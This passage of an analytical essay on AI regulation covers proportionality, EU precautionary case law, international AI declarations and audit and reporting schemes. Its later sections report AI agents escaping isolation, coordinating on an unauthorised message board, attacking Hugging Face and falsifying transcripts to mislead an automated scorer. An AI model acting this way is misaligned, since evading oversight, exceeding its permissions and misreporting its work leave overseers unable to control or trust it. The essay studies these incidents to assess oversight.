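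Suppose a safeguard costs about €50 million. There is a 60% chance that the expected harm without it is €1 million, as the developer claims, and a 40% chance that it is €1 billion. If the standard of proof is "probably", the developer wins even when it has the burden of proof, because its estimate is more likely to be right. If the standard is 95%, neither side can meet it, so whoever has the burden loses. The average expected harm is 0.4 × €1 billion + 0.6 × €1 million, or about €401 million, eight times the cost of the safeguard. A rule based only on which estimate is more likely doesn't account for how much worse it would be to wrongly omit the safeguard than to wrongly require it.

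Fry's objection that some AI harms have no calculable probability applies here too, since the 40% and 60% would be guesses. This makes the burden of proof more important, because it decides the cases where nobody can calculate the probability.

The regulator's goal matters as much as the burden. *The European risk-based approaches* (De Gregorio and Dunn, 2022) lists four possible goals, drawing on the legal scholar Cary Coglianese: eliminating all risk, reducing it to an acceptable level, reducing it until the costs become unbearable, or striking a proportionate balance between risks and costs. If everyone agreed that the probability was 1 in 100,000, the expected harm would be €10 million, so a regulator balancing risks against costs would not require the €50 million safeguard. A regulator pursuing any of the other goals might well require it, if 1 in 100,000 was above the acceptable level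 or the developer could afford the cost.

De Gregorio and Dunn conclude that EU digital law pursues a proportionate balance, in which legislators look for "optimal" precautions that do not constrain companies excessively, instead of "maximum" ones. This supports the charge of permissiveness, but they were writing about the 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The final Act is less uniform, since Article 9 refers to acceptable residual risk and Article 5 bans some practices outright.

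### The reply from the antibiotics cases

Someone who believes that a catastrophe is possible and would be extremely severe can also use proportionality to argue for restraint. If the trillion-euro catastrophe had a probability of 1 in 1,000, the same arithmetic would justify spending up to €1 billion to prevent it. At 1%, it would justify up to €10 billion, which could pay for a long delay in releasing a model.

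EU law also allows precautions that would fail a break-even calculation. Under the *precautionary principle*, authorities may act against a serious risk before scientists have proved it. *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* (Vargas and De Gregorio, 2026) summarises the criteria the Commission set out in 2000. Among other things, a precautionary measure must be proportional to the level of protection the authority has chosen. The authority must also consider costs and benefits, including non-economic ones, and review the measure as new evidence appears. Politicians thus first decide how much risk is acceptable, and whether a measure is proportional depends on that decision.

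The leading example is *Pfizer* (case T-13/99). In December 1998 the Council of the EU banned four antibiotics that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. It feared that bacteria would become resistant, spread to people and make related medicines useless. Nobody had proved that this happened. Pfizer, the only producer of virginiamycin, one of the four, challenged the ban, and Alpharma brought the parallel case about another, bacitracin zinc.

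The court upheld the ban in both cases, although the EU's own scientific committee had found too little evidence against virginiamycin to recommend withdrawing it. According to the court's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the Council could depart from the committee's opinion to protect health if it had examined all the relevant evidence carefully and impartially. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, explains that the EU institutions had to assess the risk as thoroughly as possible and have sufficient scientific indications of it, but did not have to prove that it was real. He quotes the judges' reason for leaving the decision to politicians: "Scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority."

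In Alpharma's case, the Court of First Instance applied the proportionality test step by step:

- *Would the ban work?* Alpharma argued that farmers would need stronger antibiotics to treat sick animals, so the ban would increase the danger. The judges replied that long exposure to low doses might create more resistance than short treatment, and that some harmful side effects did not make the ban manifestly inappropriate.
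- *Was there a lighter measure?* Alpharma proposed replacing the additive gradually. It could not show that this would achieve the same aim, since resistance is almost irreversible.
- *Were the losses excessive?* The judges held that public health takes precedence over economic considerations and can justify substantial losses for companies.
- *Had anyone compared costs and benefits?* Reports that the institutions had consulted contained such comparisons, and the judges found no manifest error in how the institutions weighed them.

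The ban also stayed in force while the court considered the cases. In 1999 the court's president refused to suspend it because the possible consequences for public health were "very serious", according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The companies, rather than the public, therefore bore the burden of uncertainty in the meantime.

### How far the precedent reaches

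These judgments would help an authority that wanted to restrict a dangerous AI model. The court accepted a ban on bacitracin zinc largely on evidence about similar antibiotics, so an authority could cite tests on one frontier model as evidence about others with similar abilities. A leak of model weights, like antibiotic resistance, is practically impossible to reverse.

However, the judges ruled that an authority may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk. Tests in which a model helps novices with a dangerous laboratory protocol would probably be enough to show that a risk is more than hypothetical. The agents that escaped from test environments in 2026 provide some evidence about loss of control, but a prediction that a future superintelligence will kill everyone would be much harder to support with scientific data.

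A ban on a frontier model would also be harder to defend than the ban on antibiotics in feed. Farmers did not need growth promoters to produce meat, four other antibiotics remained available, and the ban was provisional. An AI developer would point to much larger benefits and propose a less restrictive measure, such as the restricted access OpenAI adopted for Astra's cyber functions. The court might still accept a ban, but *Pfizer* does not guarantee that it would.

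The case does not show that authorities must act, either. The judges gave the institutions broad discretion and asked only whether they had made a manifest error. A Commission that looked at the same evidence and chose to wait could also expect some deference.

The precautionary principle may also not carry over to AI. Vargas and De Gregorio find that recent EU digital laws do not formally invoke it, although they see elements of it in the AI Act's bans and compute threshold for models with systemic risk. They argue that these laws judge risk mainly by fundamental rights and democratic values rather than by scientific evidence. The *Alpharma* judges applied the principle because EU law requires all policies to protect human health. That reasoning could cover a model that helps make pathogens, but it fits less well with one that manipulates voters.

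The 2018 pesticide rulings show how much depends on the regulator's preparation. The General Court of the European Union upheld restrictions on three other insecticides on the same day that it annulled the limits on fipronil. In the case of those three, a stricter law had come into force, new studies had raised concerns about bees, and the Commission had shown that the insecticides no longer met the conditions for approval. The AI Office's model evaluation unit is small, and it may find producing evidence of that quality harder than meeting the proportionality test itself.

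### Heavier and lighter duties in practice

The AI Act is the clearest case of proportionality leading to heavier duties. In the preamble, legislators call for a "proportionate and effective set of binding rules" matched to the intensity and scope of the risks, and conclude that they must therefore prohibit some practices and regulate others. They used proportionality to justify the bans as well as the exemptions for harmless software. Article 56 similarly requires the code's measures for systemic risk to be "proportionate to the risks". Under that clause, the code's drafters wrote the rule on acceptable risk and the safety margin, which go well beyond what developers of ordinary models have to do.

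The same code lightens some duties. A developer does not need outside evaluators for a particular systemic risk if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. Smaller companies may submit simplified reports. Risk scaling also served as an argument for narrowing the high-risk tier in the 2026 Omnibus.

The Council of Europe's clause leans further towards lighter duties. According to the explanatory report, which is not a binding interpretation, states may rely on existing laws, and their measures may include guidance and other non-binding steps. The report cites the "graduated and differentiated approach" as grounds for this freedom. The European Commission (2025) proposed implementing the convention in the EU through the AI Act, so the clause is unlikely to make companies' duties there heavier. A state with no AI law could use the convention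 as a reason to pass a strict one, but the clause would not require it to.

These examples suggest that the result depends largely on who does the weighing. De Gregorio and Dunn describe EU data protection law as "bottom-up" because companies assess the risks themselves, and the proposed AI Act as "top-down" because legislators assigned the risk categories. The Act's later chapter on general-purpose models is closer to bottom-up. *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* argues that companies managing systemic risk make value judgements, some of which may be political and belong to the legislature. In *Alpharma*, a case on feed additives, the judges similarly held that public institutions must determine what level of risk is unacceptable for society.

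The effect of a proportionality clause also depends on who must justify their actions. When police in the EU want to scan a crowd with live facial recognition, the state is the user of the AI system, so proportionality limits the use of AI rather than the regulation of it. The police can get authorisation only if the evidence shows that the scan is necessary and proportionate. The AI Act has no comparable requirement for a company that wants to train or release a frontier model.

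## Risk and innovation paired in international declarations

When 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, they began their declaration with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI. They then described the risks and called for governance that would address them while securing the benefits. Most AI declarations since then have followed roughly the same order.

These texts present governance largely as a means to adoption. The clearest example is the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which governments and companies agreed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by French president Emmanuel Macron. The version on the Élysée's website, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), describes AI as an "unprecedented" driver of progress, then sets out the ambition of laying "the necessary foundations for safe adoption". Independent evaluation is supposed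 to create trust and so "enable wider adoption of AI".

This reasoning supports many safeguards, since a hospital, for example, is more likely to buy a model that outsiders have tested. But it cannot support a decision never to build a system, because a system that is never built cannot be adopted. A text that relies on this reasoning can therefore treat restraint only as a delay before adoption.

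### Six declarations compared

The table compares six declarations on four questions. Text in quotation marks is official wording. The entry for the June 2026 G7 summit in Évian, France, is based on *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank.

| Text | Harms named | Catastrophe named? | What signatories undertake | Innovation |
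|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology, disinformation, loss of control | Yes: "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | To study shared risks and develop national policies | Benefits come first, and regulation should be "pro-innovation" |
| Seoul Declaration (2024) | A "broad range of risks" | No | To support safety institutes and research | An aim alongside safety and inclusivity |
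| Paris statement (2025) | Market concentration, effects on jobs and information | No | To keep cooperating, for example by monitoring effects on work | A main theme |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Security problems in general terms | No | Voluntary cooperation | Growth and wider access are main themes |
| G7 texts at Évian (2026) | Harms to children, including AI-generated abuse imagery | Not among the reported outcomes | To coordinate child protection and make rules compatible | Leaders also discussed AI infrastructure |
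| Paris Call (2026) | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control | No: "serious harm" and "large-scale damages" come closest | To evaluate models, share alerts and be able to shut models down | "Safe adoption" is the stated ambition |

Only the Bletchley Declaration mentions catastrophe. In Seoul six months later, the leaders left the most severe dangers to a separate statement by their ministers on shared thresholds.

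France then renamed its February 2025 summit the "AI Action Summit". In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that presentations on security threats were held in hotels around the city because they were not part of the main event. Olson, in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, complains that the 799-word final statement dealt more with economic opportunities than with safety.

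An essay published by eTrade for all, a digital trade partnership, argues that the summit rightly moved attention from speculative long-term dangers to jobs, market concentration and the public good. The disappearance of specific dangers from the summit's text is better evidence of this shift than the essay's observation that the signatories merely "noted" the earlier voluntary safety commitments. "Noted" expresses weak support in diplomatic language, but the leaders in Seoul had used the same verb for the companies' promises.

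Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised its lack of constraints in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"), a title that refers to the summit's seven themes as chakras.

At Évian, France invited executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to a working lunch with the G7 leaders. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. According to Tanner and colleagues, the declarations did not mention the Hiroshima Process, although its reporting framework had been updated the month before. Child protection is unusually easy to combine with support for innovation because nobody defends the harm and the remedies barely affect how companies develop frontier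 models.

The following week, the United States and 34 other countries signed the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which Tanner and colleagues describe as "aligning on a pro-growth approach to AI". They signed it at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. The statement focuses mainly on growth rather than risk. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica at that summit and signed the Paris Call less than five months later, so a government can also address growth and risk in separate forums.

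### Who signed the Paris Call

Published lists of the signatories conflict. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia). The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out Sakana AI.

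The Dutch list of countries is probably wrong. Its nine names are exactly France and the eight countries whose leaders took part in the meeting, according to an Élysée communiqué cited in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), so someone may have confused participants with signatories. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said Japan had decided not to sign, according to El Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Ziegler (2026) reports the same in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*. Britain's position is less certain, because the only evidence that it did not sign is its absence from the press lists.

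US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

### What the signatories promised

*Independent evaluation.* Governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support testing by qualified outsiders, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives evaluators a few days with each model could argue that it need not offer more.

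The signatories commit to early warning systems. They want companies and governments to share timely information about serious cyberattacks, failures of control over AI and other early signs of serious harm. They are less definite about how to do this, and will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Developers promise to build mechanisms to shut down models "within their control, including during training and internal use". This is the strongest commitment in the text, and it covers activities that mostly fall outside the AI Act's risk tiers. But it does not cover copies that have escaped or whose weights are public, and it has no rule on when developers must use the mechanism. The Seoul company commitments have such a rule, although each company sets its own threshold. Five of the ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic,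 Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere) have signed both texts, so they have promised both to build the mechanism and to follow a rule on when to use it.

Signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. How much this requires depends on the country. The EU has binding duties for frontier models. In the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

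CeSIA said that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc. Earlier in the year, the group had called for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to set common red lines and verify that companies respect them. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau objects to nothing in the text but expects it to fail without regulators to follow it up. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

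The critics are right about enforcement, since the Call sets no penalty for companies that break their promises. The public repository could still be useful, because outsiders could compare companies' test results and see which had published none. That scrutiny would put no pressure on Google or Meta unless they joined.

### Does pairing weaken the risk half?

These texts may be weak because pairing risk with innovation dilutes the discussion of risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2025 that a summit combining extreme risks, faster AI development and social issues would produce "watered down outputs". He proposed a separate process for security risks, focused narrowly on the most advanced models. The declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi fit his warning, since references to catastrophe disappeared as the agenda grew.

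The Bletchley signatories also praised innovation, yet they wrote of catastrophic harm. Pairing risk with innovation therefore cannot by itself explain why later signatories did not mention such harm. Ó hÉigeartaigh attributes much of the change in Paris to a rapid shift in political priorities, and the new US administration was openly hostile to AI regulation.

The other explanation is that declarations pair risk with praise for AI because governments that want investment in AI would not sign a list of dangers alone. Without the praise, there would be no agreed text about risk. The Bletchley Declaration best supports this view, because both the United States and China signed its warning of catastrophe.

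Leaving existential risk out of the 2025 Paris summit statement did not win American support, and it may have contributed to Britain's refusal to sign. RUSI cites a report in *The Times* that Washington had insisted on a statement without references to existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The organisers left out existential risk but kept a role for the UN, and the United States refused to sign. Britain also refused, partly because the text did too little on national security.

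Praise for innovation did not bring Washington or Tokyo into the Paris Call either, although the text is full of it. Kihara's reason for staying out was that nobody should prejudge a particular approach at this stage. He objected to being tied down, and more praise for innovation would not have changed that. The endorsement counts are consistent with this: nearly 90 in New Delhi, 35 for the Joint Statement and six governments for the Paris Call, the only one of the three with detailed commitments on dangerous models. France invited only a small group to the November meeting, which partly explains the last figure. Even so, governments seem to attract signatures mainly by leaving out duties, and they give up little by praising innovation.

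The nuclear precedent that CeSIA invokes suggests that states could obtain more in return for praising innovation in AI declarations. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons made a binding commitment not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections, in exchange for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. AI declarations also offer benefits, but they rarely make access to them conditional on accepting limits.

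Governments back innovation much more heavily than risk control. During the 2025 summit, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI. Shortly before signing the Paris Call, Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, which also signed. Four days after the Call, EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin, where European Council president António Costa said that Europe must maximise AI's opportunities and control its risks. Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reports that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe's technological sovereignty would require at least €500 billion of investment. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded public bodies testing frontier models, has a budget of about $80 million a year, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Equal sums would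 make no sense, because testing a model costs far less than building data centres, but the gap is still a better guide to governments' priorities than the balanced wording of their declarations.

### Safety language after the incidents of 2026

Ó hÉigeartaigh also predicted in 2025 that a major security incident might make governments take AI risks more seriously. The order of events supports his prediction. The G7 leaders met at Évian a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By November, after that attack and several other escapes, the French government, which had played down safety in 2025, was hosting an agreement on loss of control and emergency shutdowns.

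Neither explanation accounts for this return on its own. If pairing risk with innovation always weakened the language on risk, the Paris Call should have been as vague about dangers as the 2025 statement, because its signatories praised adoption just as warmly. If pairing were simply needed to get governments to sign, greater fear should have made them readier to do so, yet the two leading AI powers stayed away. The incidents probably changed which dangers the willing governments would name more than what they would bind themselves to do. The format may also have helped, since the November meeting concentrated on frontier models, much as Ó hÉigeartaigh had recommended.

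British prime minister Andy Burnham went further on 30 November, telling a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point and citing a letter from the AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham also said AI tools had assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before.

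He wants the G20 to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and public confidence that AI is a force for good in fields such as science and medicine. The guardrails therefore cover the benefits of AI as well as its risks.

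The G20 includes the United States and China, and its leaders adopt declarations by consensus. Trump has dismissed international guardrails, so Burnham may have to choose between a compact with real duties and one the United States will sign. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act.

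## Reporting, audit and the criticism that paperwork replaces control

Openness about risks is one of Burnham's four guardrails, and the G7 already has a voluntary scheme for it. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to answer a questionnaire on how they manage AI risks under the Hiroshima code of conduct. The OECD publishes the answers without checking whether they are true. Social scientists who study regulation have warned since the 1990s that reports and audits can replace control over the danger itself.

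### Power on audits and reputation

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). He wanted to explain why auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. No outsider can inspect everything a large organisation does, so auditors examine its system of control instead. The organisation then adopts procedures and keeps records partly to give the auditors something to examine. An auditor of fire safety might confirm that a factory has a fire policy, a trained fire officer and a log of drills, without testing the emergency exits. If people later die in a fire, the usual response is to blame that auditor or demand more auditing, so the method stays in use even after it fails.

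In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), Power argued that organisations increasingly manage the risk to their own reputation as well as, and sometimes instead of, the danger to others. Staff who expect blame keep records showing that they followed procedure. Experts qualify their opinions so heavily that nobody can hold them responsible, and such opinions are least helpful when a danger is serious and uncertain.

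Power's evidence was mostly British and qualitative, so it is better at showing how an audit can become empty than how often this happens. Records are also useful, since a bank that kept none would be much harder to supervise.

### Regulators who manage their own risks

In *A Theory of Risk Colonization* (2006), Henry Rothstein, Michael Huber and George Gaskell distinguish societal risks, which are possible harms to the public, from institutional risks, which are threats to the regulator itself, such as blame and loss of legitimacy.

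No regulator has the money, knowledge and legal power to prevent every harm, and demands for transparency make its failures more visible. Officials respond by treating their own possible failures as risks. This helps them defend their priorities and argue that some failures are acceptable, but it also creates new procedures that can fail. "A Theory of Risk Colonization" uses the term *risk colonization* for the way risk gradually comes to define what officials regulate, how they regulate it and how they justify it.

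According to the theory, officials who fear blame may regulate a minor danger heavily because newspapers are following it, and neglect a worse one that nobody is watching. The theory therefore does not predict weak regulation.

### Making the future governable

Writers influenced by the French philosopher Michel Foucault use the term *governmentality* for the ways of thinking and techniques by which authorities shape people's conduct, often by getting them to supervise themselves. François Ewald, who studied the history of insurance, wrote that "nothing is a risk in itself". People saw accidents in 19th-century factories as bad luck or somebody's fault until insurers counted them, calculated how often they happened and charged a premium. Treating accidents as a risk gave people a way to deal with them before they happened.

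A catastrophe that has never happened has no past cases to count. Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster argued in *Governing Terrorism Through Risk* (2007) that governments still treat such dangers as risks, and turn to surveillance and pre-emptive action where they cannot calculate the risk. If this is right, calling a catastrophe a risk can lead to harsh measures as easily as to routine ones.

### Risk as a tool for making a market

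In *European artificial intelligence "trusted throughout the world"* (2024), the political scientist Regine Paul argues that neither rational problem-solving nor officials' need for legitimacy fully explains why the European Commission chose a risk-based approach to AI. From documents and interviews, she concludes that the Commission used risk analysis to divide an unfamiliar field into forbidden, tightly controlled and largely free areas. This helped it create a common European market with trustworthiness as its selling point. On her account, even the bans serve the market, because they make the remaining products easier to trust.

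Other writers recommend the kind of market-making that Paul analyses critically. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that uncertainty about risk keeps companies from adopting AI, and that standard disclosures, audits and insurance would reduce it. They express a buyer's view of an investment as:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is its standard deviation (how widely the possible returns vary), and λ is the buyer's dislike of uncertainty. Suppose a hospital with a λ of 1.5 expects to gain €10 million from an AI product, with a standard deviation of €6 million. The product is worth 10 − 1.5 × 6 = €1 million to the hospital, so the hospital prefers a conventional alternative worth €2 million. If an audit report convinces the hospital that the standard deviation is only €4 million, the value of the AI product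 rises to €4 million and the hospital buys it.

In this example, the hospital knows more about the product, which is useful, but the product has not changed. Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that E(X) leaves out externalities, such as the harm from a biological weapon, unless someone adds them. They do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

### Who reports under the Hiroshima framework

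Organisations filed 25 reports in 2025. The OECD launched a revised version of the framework on 28 May 2026 and announced that more than 50 organisations had already pledged to use it (OECD, 2026). By 30 November, the OECD had published 35 reports dated 2026, but only about 20 of the 55 organisations on the pledge list had a report among them. Mistral AI, Capgemini and SoftBank had pledged but not yet reported. They can still be included in the OECD's next analysis, which will cover reports submitted by 15 January 2027.

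OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all reported, as have the Paris transport operator RATP and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Governmentality scholars would recognise the technique of having a school and a frontier developer describe themselves under the same seven headings, through which both learn to present what they do as risk management.

Participants in the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) have several reasons to report. According to the OECD, researchers who interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants found that companies wrote for different audiences, and that those writing for international bodies wanted visibility in AI governance. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Salesforce executive Paula Goldman presents reporting as good for business. Salesforce has reported in both years and contributed to the new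 version, so her article is better evidence of why a company takes part than of whether reporting makes AI safer.

OECD officials also link reporting to sales. Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said at the launch that sharing practices "will contribute to the adoption of AI", IT-Online reported. A Cohere executive at the same event called trust a condition of adoption, according to Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*. These remarks fit Paul's account well, although she developed it for the EU. They do not show that the questionnaire is lax, since an organisation can want both customers and safe products.

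### What the questionnaire asks

The original version of the HAIP reporting framework had 39 questions in seven sections, covering subjects from identifying risks to labelling AI-generated content. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the first 24 reports and draws on a survey of 110 people and interviews with some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen covered a whole company, one concentrated on particular models, and the other ten mixed the two approaches, so readers could rarely compare them directly.

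Most answers were general and hard to verify. Organisations described testing programmes but seldom gave error rates or other results, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Some foundation model developers, who face the closest public scrutiny and have the most staff to answer questions, gave less detail than smaller firms and relied on links to their own publications.

Power's theory of reputation would explain that last finding, but the wording of the questionnaire also contributed to it. Bogen and colleagues note that many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully without explaining how it does X or whether it works. Companies may also have withheld some details to protect trade secrets.

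The new version has simpler questions, more of them closed, and distinguishes between model developers, application developers and organisations that use AI. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, so readers can count how many organisations claim a practice. Closed questions also make it easier to give an acceptable answer without revealing much, although the OECD says it simplified the questions to help small firms take part.

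### Who checks the answers

The organisation itself attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, officials check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they do not assess the substance of the answers.

The OECD may remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information, acting contrary to its report or going more than a year without reporting. Somebody else would normally have to discover the inaccuracy first. A missed deadline is easier to detect. By the end of November 2026, nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had gone more than a year without reporting again.

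The OECD states that submitters are "solely responsible" for their reports and that taking part does not certify compliance with the Hiroshima code. Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell would expect such a disclaimer, because the OECD's reputation would suffer if it appeared to vouch for a company whose model then caused harm. But the disclaimer is also accurate, since the G7 asked the OECD for a voluntary reporting scheme and the OECD has no power to inspect companies.

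OpenAI's Hiroshima AI Process report was 15 months old when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Even a new report would have described OpenAI's general practices, not what its agents were doing that week.

### What disclosure can reveal

The best defence of the framework is that comparing reports exposes gaps. For example, OECD's *Governing agentic AI* analysed the 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026. Of the reporting organisations, 26 build or use AI agents, and 20 of those report specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the model and the tools, data and other software an agent can reach.

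The gap is relevant to the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation but communicated through a shared store of software packages. Nobody could have found this weakness by examining the model alone. An organisation that reads the OECD's findings could check its own agents for similar connections. The count has limits, because some organisations may assess the whole system without reporting it, and others may report an assessment that was done poorly.

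Bogen and colleagues found that writing a report also helped participants clarify who was responsible for what and identify gaps in their policies. Power's critics could fairly cite this as an example of paperwork that improves control. However, Bogen and colleagues doubt that reporting gives firms much competitive advantage, because outsiders cannot easily tell strong practices from weak ones. They recommend that reports state which parts an independent auditor has checked, when, and with what result.

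### METR at OpenAI

Outside investigators can examine much more evidence than readers of a report can. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning.

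The original plan was for two days on site. The investigators raised questions in their first report about how OpenAI had compiled the data, and OpenAI invited them back. They pointed out in their second report that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set for a third visit. They learned only then that a label they had taken for a project phase was part of the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

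The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to find out how an automated scorer would judge their work. Many had impossible tasks, and they wrongly expected the scorer to check their transcripts for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. An auditor who took these records at face value would have accepted some false entries intended to mislead a scorer.

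The case supports outside investigation, but it does not prove that the investigators found anything OpenAI would have missed. OpenAI was still investigating and drew partly on their work for its own report, so the two contributions are hard to separate. The weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that METR and Redwood disclosed in October are better evidence that outsiders can find problems a developer has left in place.

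OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and excluded from its scope earlier incidents in training, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, but METR could say whether it considered the removed material important, and stated that none was except where noted. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with developers and that not wanting to discourage future invitations had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

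According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. That could take weeks or months. US air accident investigators work in roughly this way. They have legal powers to obtain evidence, and the airline cannot edit their report.

### Four conditions for a check on outcomes

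To check how dangerous a system is, and not only how it is documented, an outside auditor needs access to the system and its raw records, and enough independence to publish unfavorable findings. The audit must also apply a standard that the developer can fail, with consequences for failing it.

| Condition | Hiroshima reports | METR's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever the organisation publishes | Messages and transcripts, within a scope OpenAI set |
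| Independence | The organisation describes itself | No fee, but about $400,000 of free computing credits and a right of redaction for OpenAI |
| Standard to fail | Every question answered, with working links | None, since the task was to establish what happened |
| Consequences | Possible removal from a list | Publicity, with remedies left to OpenAI |

METR met the condition of access well and that of independence fairly well, but the arrangement did not require OpenAI to act on the findings. A law can supply the other two conditions.

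### The Illinois audit law

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. From 2028 it requires an annual independent audit of every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that similar frontier AI laws in California and New York require no audits. The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for an external auditor, but the accord is voluntary.

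The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

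The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* predates the text Pritzker signed. It lets the auditor see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. This gives the auditor a legal right to documents, whereas METR had to rely on an invitation. The text does not expressly give the auditor a right to test the model.

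To keep the audit independent, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements for safety frameworks. These require the developer to set its own capability thresholds and safeguards, publish them in a framework, and follow that framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority.

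This is very close to what Power described. A developer could set a reckless threshold, follow it carefully and still comply. Yet the law also turns a voluntary promise into a commitment an outsider can check and a state can enforce. If a developer states in its framework that it will halt work on a model at a certain threshold and then carries on, it has broken the law. The signatories to the Seoul commitments also promised not to proceed, but breaking that promise was not illegal.

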